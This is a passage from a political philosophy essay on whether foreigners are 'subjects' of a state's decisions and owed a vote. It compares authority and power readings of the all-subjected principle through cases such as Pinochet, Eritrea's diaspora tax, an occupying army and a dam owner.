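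Beckman's first objection to Goodin is that many "universal" laws have limits. Universal jurisdiction over piracy covers only international waters. Swedish law makes sex with a child a crime wherever it happens, but provides for prosecution only if the suspect is in Sweden. Goodin could answer that a person is subject to a law even if nobody prosecutes her. Beckman agrees when the reason for not prosecuting is weak evidence or incompetence. But sometimes officials decline to prosecute because they conclude that the law doesn't apply to the suspect, and Beckman argues that in those cases she isn't subject to it.

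Beckman's main example is Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. In 1998 a Spanish prosecutor charged him with crimes against humanity, although he was not Spanish. British authorities arrested him in London at Spain's request. British courts, up to the House of Lords, spent many months considering whether the charges and the extradition request were valid, until the government released him because of his health. Beckman concludes that Pinochet was subject only to the authority of the state where he happened to be.

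The example doesn't quite show this. It shows only that Britain decided whether to hand Pinochet over, as one would expect if enforcement is territorial. Goodin's argument concerns the earlier question of whether Spanish law claimed that Pinochet ought not to have done what he did in Chile. Spain could have made this claim, and many people could have accepted it, even if Britain had never arrested him.

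The effects doctrine gives Beckman a better case. In 1996 the European Union made it illegal for European companies to comply with certain American sanctions and let them recover their losses. It also barred European courts from giving effect to the American claims. American law then required a manager in Paris to break off a contract, while European law forbade her to break it off for that reason, and the two could not both settle what she ought to do.

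Taxes on people abroad can produce the same conflict. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and Eritrea levies two per cent of the income of Eritreans abroad, many of whom fled the country. Eritrean officials enforce the tax by denying people who don't pay it services such as a new passport or permission to return. In 2014 Canada ordered the Eritrean consulate in Toronto to stop collecting it, and the Swedish parliament declared it illegal. Beckman infers that Eritreans in these countries were not subject to the tax. If he is right, a refugee who pays in order to visit her mother has no claim on this ground to a vote in Eritrea, even if she had little choice about paying.

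But he also wants to cover countries that raise no objection. Following Raz, he holds that a norm that merely permits an action still regulates it. If Europe had never blocked the American claims, they would have had legal effect there only because European law tolerated them, so European law would still have governed.

This argument proves too much, because a state permits almost everything it doesn't forbid. It would therefore already regulate everything people do on its territory, and no foreign law could ever apply to anyone there. The same reasoning would deny private associations any authority over their members. Swedish law permits people to collect stamps on Wednesdays, yet on Beckman's own theory a Stockholm club can forbid its members to do so at a club meeting, and the members are its subjects. He might answer that a legal system excludes only other legal systems. Cass's objection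 to exclusivity would then apply, since a state that willingly lets its residents obey a foreign rule is not in conflict with that rule.

Property taxes show how strict Beckman's account is. Suppose an American living in Ohio owns a house in New Zealand and gets a tax bill for it. New Zealand officials claim that she ought to pay because the law requires it, and the American government doesn't object. Beckman holds that she has an incentive to pay but that the law doesn't apply to her while she is abroad. It would be more natural to say that she owes the tax. She seems to meet the authority reading's checklist for being a subject of New Zealand in this one respect, and Beckman excludes her only by adding a condition that the reading doesn't seem to need.

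### Borrowed law and borrowed police

Andrić defends the all-subjected principle but has argued that it includes the wrong foreigners, whether subjection means being bound or being coerced. Suppose one country has an excellent traffic code. To save effort, a neighbouring country passes a one-line statute adopting that code, including any future amendments, as its own law. The first country now plans to add a speed limit, which the neighbours hate.

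If being legally bound by a rule is enough to earn a vote on it, the neighbours should have a vote on the new limit, since it will bind them. Yet it seems clear that they shouldn't, because the first country is only regulating its own roads and the neighbours can repeal their statute whenever they like. Andrić rejects the reply that the foreign code doesn't count because it binds them only indirectly, arguing that a judge's sentence also binds only by way of another law and needs democratic authorization as much as any statute.

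For the coercion version, he adds an agreement that lets the first country's police patrol the neighbours' motorways and fine speeding drivers. The police now coerce the neighbours under the first country's code. But the neighbours invited them, and it still seems wrong to give the neighbours a vote on the code.

One could exclude them by counting only people who are *normally* subject to a state's decisions, much as Eva Erman does. Andrić rejects this because it also excludes people who should have a say. If the first country imposed its code on the neighbours uninvited and sent its police to enforce it, the neighbours would have every reason to demand a say, even though they weren't normally subject to its decisions.

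The counterexample works against a principle on which being legally bound is enough to be owed a vote. It works less well against the authority reading, on which subjection depends on who claims the neighbours' obedience. The legislators who write the code claim obedience only from their own population, while the neighbours' parliament claims that the neighbours ought to follow the code, whatever it contains. The neighbours are therefore subject to their own parliament and should have a vote on the one-line statute, as Andrić also thinks. The patrols are harder to classify, but the officers get their standing on foreign roads from the same agreement. In the uninvited version, the first country claims the neighbours' obedience itself, and they become its subjects if enough people accept the claim.

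### Foreigners in and out

The accounts disagree most about people who are abroad when a state makes a law.

| Account of scope | Foreigners abroad who are subject | Foreigners abroad who are not |
|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | Everyone the text covers, which for a law with no stated limits is the whole world | People the text excludes, such as Australians under a ban for residents of Sweden |
| Wording, with an implied territorial limit (the mixed reading) | People over whose conduct the state expressly claims jurisdiction | Everyone else, for ordinary domestic laws |
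| Reach of coercion | People whom the state could punish, or whose assets it could seize, if they broke the law | People beyond its reach, whatever the text says |
| Exclusive legal determination (Beckman) | Nobody, as long as they stay abroad | Everyone, including taxed citizens and owners of property |

The letter ordering B's residents to stay indoors makes them subjects on the first two accounts, provided A's law lets its government give such orders to people abroad. They are not subjects on Beckman's account, because B's own legal system governs what people in B do. On the coercion account, whether they are subjects depends on what A could do to someone who went out.

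None of the four accounts includes the residents of B in the decision that matters most to them, A's decision to permit the laboratory. Each account links a person to a particular law. If A has a worldwide law against torture, the residents of B may have a claim to vote on that law, but the permit sets conditions only for the laboratory. The political theorist David Miller suggests giving foreigners a vote if a state applies a significant proportion of its laws to them, and a few criminal laws that apply worldwide fall far short of that. In a working paper, Goodin and Arrhenius object that counting laws is arbitrary, since parliament can put the same duties into one statute or ten. The laws would have to be weighed by how much they matter to the people under them, which amounts to asking how those people are affected. This is one reason Goodin and Arrhenius prefer to treat the all-subjected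 principle as part of the all-affected principle.

They add that people can be "subject" to a decision in the sense that it exposes them to harm, even if nobody has passed a law. Their examples include a decision to go to war. The permit for the laboratory puts the residents of B in much the same position.

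## Subjection as being under another's effective power

A decision in state A does not make the residents of state B subjects merely because something in A could hurt them. People who live on the slopes of a volcano are also exposed to harm, but they are not in anyone's power. Defenders of the power reading disagree about what more is needed. For Arash Abizadeh it is coercion, for Philip Pettit domination, for Niko Kolodny one person's standing below another, and for Terry Macdonald power that shapes how far people can run their own lives. None of these relations depends on a claim to obedience. Bloks (2024), in *Democratic Boundary Problems*, calls subjection to a state's coercive power "de facto" and the subjection that comes with legal duties and legal powers "de jure".

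### Coercion by force or threat

Coercion is such a common test of subjection that Bauböck (2018), in *Democratic inclusion*, calls the whole principle "all subject to coercion". Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, gives the most developed account of this test and distinguishes three ways in which a state coerces people. Its agents use physical force on them, as when police drag someone away. Its laws authorize such force, as section 25 of Canada's Criminal Code does for officers who act on reasonable grounds. The state also makes threats through its laws, as in section 235 of the same code, which sets life imprisonment as the punishment for murder.

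A threat puts no pressure on someone who never hears of it, but Abizadeh holds that an authorization can subject people to coercion without their knowledge. Suppose a secret order allows the police to seize a journalist. On his account, the order already subjects her to coercion, because armed people now stand ready to act against her.

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) uses Joseph Raz's three conditions of an autonomous life to explain why coercion matters. A person needs the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from other people's wills. A soldier who blocks a road takes away an option, as a rockfall would, but he also puts the traveller under his will. So coercion always invades independence, even if the traveller still has plenty of other places to go. Abizadeh concludes that coercive state practices must either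 end or have a justification that respects the autonomy of the people they coerce.

This explains why a robber doesn't owe his victim a vote. He coerces her, but robbery should stop, so there is no continuing practice for her to help decide on.

It is less obvious how much coercion is enough. David Miller, in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), distinguishes coercion from prevention and argues that prevention need not undermine autonomy. In one of his examples, as Abizadeh reports it, Jane tells Peter that she won't join him for dinner if he chooses a particular Thai restaurant. She rules out one option and leaves him many good ones, so she hardly invades his autonomy. Abizadeh agrees, but argues that if Jane credibly threatened to kill Peter or lock him up for eating there, she would invade his autonomy however many other restaurants there were.

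Abizadeh's threshold is therefore physical force, and it doesn't matter whether the person wants to do the forbidden thing. A contented servant with no wish to leave his master is still coerced if the master would have him beaten for trying. Abizadeh seems right about this. Most criminal laws forbid one thing and leave many others open, so on Miller's test they would need no democratic justification.

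This version includes everyone whom a state forces, threatens with force or has authorized its agents to force, whether or not they think the state is legitimate. Its implications are less clear if the dam's owner floods the village. Abizadeh defines force as physically acting on someone's body or restricting the space in which it can move, and a flood does both. But Abizadeh objects to coercion because it puts one person under another's will, and the owner isn't trying to make the villagers do anything. If the definition covers only cases to which this objection applies, the villagers are not subjects. Much the same is true whenever harm is a by-product of something else.

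### Domination

Isaiah Berlin thought a choice was free when other people had left every door open, including doors the chooser doesn't want to use. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper. If someone could shut the door whenever he liked, a person who walks through does so with his permission. Pettit says the doorkeeper has "standby" control over her choice even if he never touches the door.

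On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that he can interfere with it more or less at his own discretion, with little or no difficulty or danger. He can interfere by removing an option, misleading her about it, or attaching a penalty, which replaces the option with a worse one. It is interference even if she welcomes it. Only agents can interfere in this sense. An illness may leave someone unable to travel, but it doesn't put her under anyone's control. Poverty and sexist norms matter to Pettit mainly because they leave some people in the power of others.

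Domination comes in degrees. A mugger has power over his victim by chance and only for a moment, while a husband whose culture or law gives him power over his wife has it every day. Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" as a practical threshold. People are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The reason has to be good, so a timid person isn't dominated merely because she feels afraid. The test works well enough for a tenant and her landlord, but it is harder to apply when the dominator lives on another continent and has never heard of the person he dominates.

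Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), divides domination into three elements. The weaker party depends on a relationship that she can't leave without loss, the other party has more power, and he can use it arbitrarily, meaning that no effective rules, procedures or shared goals constrain him. A tenant who could easily find another flat is hardly dominated, and neither is one whose lease the courts will enforce. On Lovett's account, then, rules can reduce domination even if the people they protect had no part in writing them, so showing that someone is dominated is not enough to show that she should have a vote.

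Pettit relies more on control by the people who are subject to the power, and he has in mind mainly a society's adult and relatively permanent residents. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, whom Bloks cites for grounding the all-subjected principle in freedom from domination, offer an argument for this focus on residents. They argue that a legal duty alone does not change a person's options, but a penalty does if the state can impose it. Democratic rights, in their view, are not meant to regulate force without law. So they count people as subjects only if those people have legal duties that the state can enforce, which in practice limits the demos to residents.

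They concede that a state can also dominate people abroad, for instance by polluting their environment or putting economic pressure on them. They reply that interference abroad is rarely without consequences for the state, since it may face resistance from other states and constraints under international law, and that people abroad have their own governments to object on their behalf.

This protects the citizens of a powerful state much better than those of a weak one, and a polluter may face no consequences for fumes that drift across a border. It is also unclear why a theory of domination should require a legal duty. If the complaint is about depending on someone else's goodwill, it applies fully to the villagers below the dam, even though the owner has never laid down a rule for them.

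### Standing below another's superior power

Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), thinks the underlying complaint is about rank, not freedom. People object to being another person's inferior. A woman can be a man's inferior because he has more power over her than she has over him, or because he has authority over her, meaning that she generally does what he says. Kolodny treats these as separate grounds of complaint. A kidnapper who gives no orders has power over his hostage, while a guru may have considerable authority over followers who have the power to throw him out.

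Being under another's power doesn't always make a person inferior. Two farmers who could each burn down the other's barn have power over each other, but neither ranks below the other. Even unequal power may be unobjectionable if, for example, the weaker person is free to leave, the stronger has to answer to her, or his power extends only to a few minor matters. In politics, Kolodny's remedy is to give everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions, so that no individual has a greater share in directing the state's power.

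This version includes people who stand below others in a relation that nothing sufficiently tempers. Because inferiority is a relation between persons, a foreigner's complaint would be less about state A than about its citizens, who can direct a power over her that she cannot direct herself. But Kolodny is mainly concerned with people in continuing social relations. It is doubtful that strangers who never deal with each other rank above or below one another, even if one could ruin the other.

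### Public power over people's autonomy

In *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008), Macdonald argues that democracy should control "public power", which is roughly power that affects people's capacity to lead autonomous lives in a way that calls for those people to control it. Companies and charities, as well as states, can hold it. An aid organization that decides which refugee camps will get clean water may shape the lives of the people there more than any ministry does. Macdonald holds that these people are the organization's stakeholders and should share in controlling it, if necessary through representatives.

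The threshold depends on how much the power matters to people's autonomy. A shop that stops selling someone's favourite tea falls below it, but an employer on whom a whole town depends may well be above it. *The Sovereignty Conundrum* (Radnóti, 2023) also addresses private power, discussing global capital and social media companies as cases of illegitimate rule. Of the four versions, Macdonald's depends most on how power affects people's lives and least on the position of whoever holds it.

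### Fraser's governance structures

Nancy Fraser's position lies between the authority and power readings. In *Scales of Justice* (2008), she argues that everyone subject to a "governance structure" has standing as a subject of justice in relation to it. A governance structure sets the ground rules for how people interact. States are the usual example, but Fraser also includes bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund.

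Suppose the Fund lends money to a government on condition that it stops subsidizing fertilizer. The condition is addressed to the government, so the Fund has not claimed any farmer's obedience. A farmer there is not subject to the Fund on Beckman's theory, but she probably is on Fraser's, because the Fund helps set the terms on which she farms and trades. This brings Fraser close to the power reading, though she also requires rules, as the authority reading does. Fraser had earlier accepted the all-affected principle but gave it up because almost everything affects almost everyone. A factory whose smoke drifts over the farmer's fields doesn't govern her, even though it affects her and may be able to ruin her.

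Fraser's principle also determines whose claims count when people argue about the justice of an arrangement, and someone can have that standing without being entitled to vote.

### How power differs from an effect

All four versions need a way to distinguish people an agent has in its power from people it merely affects. That distinction rests mainly on three features.

How much power one agent has over another depends partly on discretion. A court clerk who has to stamp an eviction order affects the tenant a great deal but has no power over whether she stays. The judge has some, and a landlord who can evict her for any reason or none has much more.

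Another is control over the outcome. Many people may jointly bring about a result that none of them controls. *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle* (Hayward 2024) illustrates this with the schools of Detroit. In 1974 the US Supreme Court rejected a plan to desegregate schools across the boundary between the city and its suburbs. A concurring judge attributed the segregation in the city's schools to "unknown and perhaps unknowable factors" such as migration and private fears. Hayward replies that official rules had given white families a reason to move. From the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, had marked down houses in areas with "incompatible racial and social groups". A white buyer who wanted an insured mortgage therefore had to look in an all-white area.

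The agency had power over the city's black residents because it could have changed its rules, but no single buyer had such power. Hayward goes further, arguing that norms built into laws, buildings and habits exercise power even if no one controls them. This is a useful correction to theories that look only at single decisions. But if power doesn't need a holder, it is hard to say how it differs from a set of effects.

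The third feature is lack of exit. The grower who lost her market to the ban on imported flowers can try to sell elsewhere, and the easier this is, the less power those who imposed the ban have over her.

A case from Robert Nozick, which Warren discusses in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), suggests that these features aren't quite enough. Several people want to marry a woman who loves someone else. The choice is entirely at her discretion, she controls the outcome, and her suitors can't easily stop loving her. But it would be absurd to call them her subjects. This seems to be because she takes away nothing they could have had without her, since no one could marry her without her consent. Power over people must therefore include the ability to make their options worse than they would be if the power-holder left them alone.

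The billionaire geoengineer in the novel that Fung and Gray retell is a much harder case. A farmer abroad might face worse storms after he starts firing sulfur into the atmosphere. He has discretion because no government at home restrains him. She has no exit, since the whole planet shares one atmosphere and she would lose her farm if she moved. The storms also leave her worse off than if he had not fired the sulfur.

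His control is less complete. He can decide whether the planet cools, but he can't choose where the storms hit, and he may not know that she exists. He is like a dam owner who can open the gates but can't tell which of several valleys will flood. It seems reasonable to say that the owner has power over the people in all the valleys, because he controls whether they face the risk.

The versions of the power reading disagree about the farmer:

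- Coercion: she is probably not a subject. He makes no threats and wants nothing from her, although a very literal reading of Abizadeh's definition of force might include her.
- Domination: on Pettit's definition she probably is a subject, because he can damage her prospects whenever he likes. So is a farmer whose weather has improved, since the same gun could ruin her next year.
- Superior power: she has no comparable hold over him, so she is his inferior if two strangers can stand in such a relation.
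- Public power: she is a subject if the storms threaten her livelihood. Someone who only gets a cloudier summer isn't.

Fraser would probably exclude the farmer because the billionaire sets no rules for anyone. That might change if the billionaire kept managing the climate for years and governments began to plan around his schedule.

Two details of the case affect who holds the power. If foreign governments can send soldiers to stop him, as one does in the novel, he can't interfere without danger, and on Pettit's definition he dominates people less. Fung and Gray also imagine that the United States is well governed and that its people support the project because they expect to benefit. American voters could then stop him but choose not to, so they would have the farmer in their power, and she could claim a share in their decision as well as in his.

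### Does the power reading collapse into the all-affected principle?

If a farmer can be subject to a man who has never heard of her, it may seem that "subject" just means "affected". Warren describes subjection as one important kind of affectedness. On his version of the all-affected principle, the effects that count are those on people's self-development and self-determination, including effects that amount to domination. The two terms also converge on a republican reading of "affected". If being affected means that a state is in a position to interfere with someone, then the all-affected principle includes everyone the state could dominate. In a chapter that Fung and Gray summarize, Sean Gray defends the all-affected principle in this way, arguing that influence should track power.

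The objection may mean that everyone under another's power is also affected by it. Most theorists would accept this, and Bloks reports that subjection usually implies affectedness but not the reverse. This does not undermine the power reading. Every theft is a loss, but theft is still a distinct wrong, and a person can lose money without anyone having stolen it. The objection is more serious if it means that everyone who is affected is also under someone's power, because the power reading would then exclude none of them.

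The best reply is that being affected by someone and being in their power can each occur without the other. Nozick's suitors are affected by the woman's decision but are not in her power. People harmed by the combined choices of thousands of house buyers are not in anyone's power either, unless some agency controls the result. And the villagers below the dam are in the owner's power even in a year when he does nothing and the village prospers.

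A defender of the all-affected principle might answer that the villagers are affected because the owner could have flooded them. That is true on Goodin's version of the principle, which includes everyone whom a possible decision could affect. But his version also includes people whom an agent could harm only if it first became much stronger. Pettit counts only the power that an agent already has, so a man who might one day buy the dam does not yet have the village in his power.

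The two principles also give different reasons for complaint, and so call for different remedies. Someone who complains about an effect should be satisfied if the effect stops or she gets full compensation. The villagers could accept generous compensation for last year's flood and still object that the owner can flood them again next year. They would have no such objection if he gave up control of the gates.

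The reply works well for domination and superior power, and for coercion too, since force and threats are a small part of the ways people affect one another. It works badly for Macdonald because her test is close to Warren's. She asks how power affects people's autonomy, and Warren asks how decisions affect their self-determination and self-development. The only remaining difference is that Macdonald requires someone to hold the power, while Warren is willing to count the effects of markets, for which no one in particular may be responsible. In practice the two tests will often select the same people.

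### Unused power and the probability of its use

The villagers' case assumes that a power can reduce freedom even if nobody uses it. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that an unused power reduces a person's freedom only insofar as it makes it probable that someone will prevent her from doing things.

Their view is more flexible than it may seem, because they consider combinations of actions as well as single ones. Suppose a tenant is free to criticize her landlord in the local paper and free to stay in her flat, but not to do both, because he would evict her if she criticized him. The landlord has already reduced her overall freedom, even if she never criticizes him and he never evicts her. On the simplest version of the view, if there is a 30 per cent chance that he would evict her for criticizing him, then criticizing him and staying counts as 70 per cent of an option.

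Pettit wants to say more than this. Berlin objected that if freedom only required getting what one prefers, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit has elsewhere made the similar objection that if freedom were measured by the probability of interference, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master until the master no longer felt like interfering.

Carter and Kramer have a good answer. A slave who has to keep flattering his master can't be rude to him and go unpunished, or stop smiling and expect to be left alone, and their measure counts these losses. The two sides disagree only about a master who would not interfere whatever the slave did. Kramer gives the example of a gentle giant who lives near a village and could easily subjugate it, but wants only to be left in peace. If there is practically no chance that the giant will ever use his strength, Kramer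 thinks the villagers are as free as if he weren't there. Pettit thinks they can do as they like only because the giant allows it.

Carter and Kramer's position is attractive as an account of how much a person can do, since the giant's neighbours can do everything they could do without him. But a claim to a say concerns who decides, and on that question Pettit has the stronger case. A doorkeeper with a perfectly reliable character still decides whether the door stays open, so the people who use it could reasonably ask for a key even if they trust him completely.

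Counting capacity alone is a problem because so many agents have it. Any state with long-range missiles could destroy a town almost anywhere, and any crowd could overpower a person walking past. Pettit can exclude some of these cases. An unorganized crowd of strangers is not yet an agent with a power to use, and a state that fears retaliation can't strike without danger. But on his view, people in countries with no allies and no means of retaliation are still in the power of every state that could attack them with impunity. Including them all would make the electorate large, though the view describes their situation fairly.

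Measuring subjection by probability removes some people from the electorate and adds others. It excludes people living below a dam if the owner would never open the gates. But it includes them if he also neglects the wall so that it will probably burst, even though he does not want to flood anyone. Pettit can include them too, but he has to argue that the owner interferes at will by letting the wall decay, since the owner could repair it and chooses not to.

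### A checklist for each version

The following questions concern a person and an agent, which may be a state, a company or an individual. Under a given version, the person is a subject if the answer to each of that version's questions is yes. Whether she should therefore have a vote also depends on whether the agent's power should continue at all and whether a vote would give her any control over it.

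Coercion (Abizadeh):

1. Does the agent use physical force on her, threaten her with it, or authorize others to use it on her?
2. Does this put her under the agent's will, instead of merely causing her harm?

Domination (Pettit and Lovett):

1. Can the agent remove her options, make them worse or mislead her about them?
2. Can it do so at its own discretion, without much difficulty or danger?
3. Would it be costly for her to get out of its reach? (Lovett makes this a separate condition.)
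4. Is the power free of effective control, whether by her (Pettit) or by rules that bind the agent (Lovett)?

Superior power (Kolodny):

1. Does another person, alone or with others, have more power over her than she has over him?
2. Do they stand in a relation in which one can rank below the other?
3. Is there too little to temper the inequality, such as an easy exit or an equal say in how he uses the power?

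Public power (Macdonald):

1. Does some identifiable agent hold the power?
2. Does the power seriously affect her capacity to lead an autonomous life?
3. Does protecting that capacity require that she share control over the power?

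## Does power that claims no authority escape the demand for democracy?

A ruler who governs by force alone, and never says that anyone ought to obey him, has power over people without claiming authority over them. If the authority reading is right, these people are not his subjects and have no democratic claim against him. A ruler who does claim obedience could then escape his democratic duties by dropping the claim and keeping his soldiers. The main objection to the authority reading, called the exemption objection, is that a ruler's democratic duties can't depend on something he can give up without losing anything.

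### The occupying army

Suppose an army captures a town. Its commander imposes a nine o'clock curfew, requires every household to hand over a tenth of its grain, and allows anyone who objects to appeal to a military court. He declares that residents have a duty to comply, and some accept that he is now the lawful authority. On Beckman's account, all the townspeople are his subjects, including those who reject his authority. They have a claim to a vote only if a military government ought to be democratic at all. Suppose it ought to be, at least to the extent of letting them elect a council to set the curfew and the grain levy.

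After six months the commander decides that the decrees are more trouble than they are worth. He takes down the notices, closes the court and tells his soldiers to stop explaining themselves. They shoot at anyone they see in the street after nine, and they take grain when they run short. The residents work out the pattern and stay indoors at night, as they would keep off a road where rocks fall, but nobody claims any longer that they ought to. On the authority reading, the residents stopped being subjects when the commander stopped claiming authority, and so they lost their claim to elect a council.

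They are no freer to go out than before, they have lost the court, and without published rules they have to guess what will get them shot. It would be odd if these changes also made the commander less answerable to them.

A government can make a similar switch without shooting anyone. To keep foreigners out, it can pass a law that forbids them to enter without a visa, or it can pass no law and build a wall that nobody can climb. Suppose the law would make the foreigners its subjects and so give them a claim to a say. The wall would keep out just as many people without giving them that claim, so a government that didn't want to hear from them would have a reason to prefer the wall.

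### Nagel's argument and Julius's reply

The objection comes from a debate about the distribution of wealth. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that demands for social and economic equality hold only among people under the same sovereign power. A state forces its members to follow its rules and expects them to accept those rules as made in their name. Because it asks for their acceptance, it owes them a justification for the inequalities the rules produce.

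Mráz (2010), in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, separates two conditions in this argument. There must be a coercive political authority, and the people it coerces must count as responsible for what it imposes. Miklosi, in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, traces the second condition to the idea that an inequality can be unjust only if some agents are responsible for it. Nagel thought that international bodies don't meet such conditions, because nobody imposes their norms in the name of all the individuals whose lives they affect. He said much the same of immigration controls, which a state enforces against foreigners but doesn't ask them to accept.

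A. J. Julius replied in "Nagel's Atlas" (2006) that this view has a perverse consequence. If a regime owes people equal treatment because it demands their acceptance, a regime that coerces them without demanding acceptance owes them less. A tyrant who openly rules by terror would have fewer duties of justice than one who pretends to rule on his people's behalf.

In *Nagel's Atlas*, the blogger Harry (2005) recommended an early version of Julius's paper. The political philosopher Chris Bertram commented that there was something silly about justice that switches on and off, since on Nagel's view global justice would begin only on the first morning of a world state. Julius's alternative, as Bertram describes it, lets the demands of redistribution grow gradually as people develop cooperative projects across borders. Another commenter, James Wimberley, thought that Nagel had no clear place for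 the European Union, which isn't a state but whose law gave him a right to live in Spain and bound the Spanish courts.

The notes for Pomona College's undergraduate course *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) raise a related worry. People who live under a monarch or dictator are less responsible for the rules than citizens of a democracy, so Nagel's argument might make the case for equality weaker under authoritarian rule, which would also be perverse.

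This second worry doesn't apply to the authority reading. On Beckman's account, a king who claims obedience has subjects whether or not he pretends to act in their name, and denying them a vote doesn't weaken their claim to one. Julius's worry does apply, because both Nagel's theory and the authority reading make what a power-holder owes people depend on what he asks of them. But it applies only by analogy, since Julius and Nagel were arguing about wealth, not votes.

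Julius's own theory has trouble with this too. He connects justice with co-option, which is roughly getting other people's actions to serve one's own purposes. The commander who seizes grain co-opts the farmers who grew it. But if he shells the town because it blocks his line of fire, he isn't using the residents for anything. Julius would have to explain why using people calls for a justification that killing them does not. Otherwise his theory also has an exemption, for those who harm people without using them.

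### Can anyone rule by force alone?

A defender of Nagel can answer this objection by arguing that hardly anybody rules without claiming authority. Nagel held that an occupying or colonial power that claims political authority doesn't purport to rule by force alone. It expects the population to uphold its laws as participants, even though they had no part in making them, so in a sense it imposes the laws in their name.

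One can extend this answer to the commander after he has taken down his notices. He still needs people to run the waterworks and bake bread. He doesn't have enough soldiers to watch every engineer, so he will eventually tell the engineers to turn up on Mondays and expect them to do so unsupervised. The shooting after nine may also be more than force. If his soldiers treat a person in the street as someone who has broken the curfew, and not merely as a target, they are still applying the rule even though the notice is gone.

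This is a good answer in the case of governments. Anyone who wants to run a society needs most of its members to follow his instructions without constant supervision, so he can't realistically give up his claim to their obedience. The answer also covers rulers who give up the claim only in words. A commander whose officers still reproach and punish people for disobedience is claiming their obedience, even if he announces that he claims nothing.

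But the answer depends on the power-holder needing something from the people in his power. The owner of the dam doesn't need the villagers below it to do anything, and neither does a state whose factories send fumes over the border, or the laboratory in state A. They can keep their power without claiming anyone's obedience. So the answer defends the authority reading in cases where both readings would count people as subjects, but does little to defend it where the readings disagree.

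### Force as a different kind of wrong

Beckman has an answer that would work even if rule by force alone were common. He treats democracy as a method for making rules that claim to regulate people, so it does not apply where nobody makes such rules. Once the commander gives up his decrees and only shoots people and steals their grain, he is no longer making rules without the residents' consent.

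These acts are wrong no matter who votes on them. Nagel, too, thought that the most basic rights are universal and don't depend on shared institutions. International law likewise places duties on an occupying army, whether or not the occupation is lawful. So the commander has escaped the demand for democracy only by committing wrongs at least as serious.

On this view, someone who exercises power without claiming authority has not gained an exemption from the demand for democracy. A shopkeeper has a duty to give customers the right change. A robber who empties a customer's purse has no such duty, because it applies only to buying and selling, but nobody would say he has found a loophole, since he is guilty of robbery instead.

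The comparison is a good reply to the charge that the authority reading excuses the commander. It is less convincing as an account of what the residents can complain about. While the decrees were in force, they could object that a man they hadn't chosen was deciding when they could leave their houses, and he still decides that after the notices come down.

Sean Gray's *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion* identifies two complaints that people can have when others decide without them, domination and usurpation. Usurpation means that others make your decisions for you without involving you. The residents could make both complaints under the decrees. Without the decrees, the domination gets worse because the soldiers no longer follow any rules. The usurpation arguably continues, since the commander still decides how the residents live, even though he no longer tells them they ought to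 live that way.

Beckman could accept both complaints and still deny that they are relevant to democracy. Gray considers them central to it, because he thinks the goal of democratic inclusion is to equalize power. He imagines that the United States passes a law allowing factories to pump heavy pollution into Canada, then changes its mind and never puts the law into effect. The law gives no orders to anyone in Canada, and no Canadian breathes any fumes. Gray argues that Canadians should still object to their position, because the United States could bring the law back whenever it liked.

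This is partly a dispute about the word "democracy". Beckman could reserve the word for rule-making and still allow that people under naked power (power that claims no authority) have some other claim to share in controlling it. Some compromise views are similar. If he says they are entitled only to protection from harm, he needs a further argument, because what else people are owed doesn't follow from a definition of democracy.

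The robber is also a convenient example, because robbery should stop. The owner of a dam may have built it lawfully and may run it with reasonable care, and people may badly need the electricity. He claims no authority over the villagers, so on the authority reading they have no claim to a say. But unlike the robber's victims, they may have no other wrong to complain of. If their only objection is that their safety depends on decisions they have no part in, the authority reading does not support it.

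### Outvoting the victims

Andrić, in the volume Bowman edited, infers that excluding B's citizens is not what makes War wrong, because the war would be just as wrong if they could vote and lost. He separates the question of whether a group includes the right people to decide a matter from the question of whether it should be entitled to decide it once every other consideration, including human rights, is counted too. He thinks A's electorate includes the right people because the decision doesn't govern anybody in B, but the war's wrongness can still mean that the electorate shouldn't be entitled to make it.

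Andrić gives no numbers, but adding some helps test his argument. Suppose A has 60 million voters, who support the war by 33 million to 27 million, and B has 5 million voters, all of whom oppose it. The war still passes, by 33 million to 32 million.

A's government could hardly tell the people of B that the war is now acceptable because they have had their say. Andrić doesn't commit to one explanation of why War and Pollution are wrong. A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, might say that attacking or poisoning one's neighbours is one of them. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might say that the world goes better if states can settle their own subsidies and demolish their own churches but can't decide to attack or pollute each other.

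Excluding B's citizens could still have been a second wrong. Similarly, a surgeon who operates while drunk and without the patient's consent does two things wrong, even though getting consent would not have made it acceptable to operate drunk.

Applying the same test within a single state makes the problem clearer. Suppose 50 million citizens can vote, 5 million residents from a religious minority can't, and parliament bans the minority's worship. If the minority gets the vote and loses a referendum on the ban, the ban is as unjust as before. By Andrić's reasoning, then, the exclusion was never the decisive objection to the ban. Yet the ban binds the minority, so his own principle says they should have had a vote on it all along, even if that vote would not have put the wrong right.

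He could accept this, because his argument is mainly defensive. Critics of the all-subjected principle say that it gives the wrong answer in War, since it lets A decide alone. He shows that someone who holds the principle can still condemn the war. But his argument can't establish that the people of B had no claim to a vote, because it assumes that A's decision doesn't govern them. Anyone who holds the power reading will reject that assumption, at least for an invasion.

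To test whether exclusion matters in itself, we need a case in which the decision isn't already wrong for another reason. Suppose A operates a dam on a river that flows into B and has to choose between two schedules for releasing the water, one that suits farmers in A and one that suits farmers in B. Neither schedule floods anyone or breaks a treaty. It seems to me that the people of B can still reasonably object that A decided without them, and that their objection is to the exclusion itself. Perhaps they should ask for negotiations between the two governments rather than votes in A. Someone who agrees with Andrić about Economy, where A chooses which industry to subsidize, may think they have no such objection.

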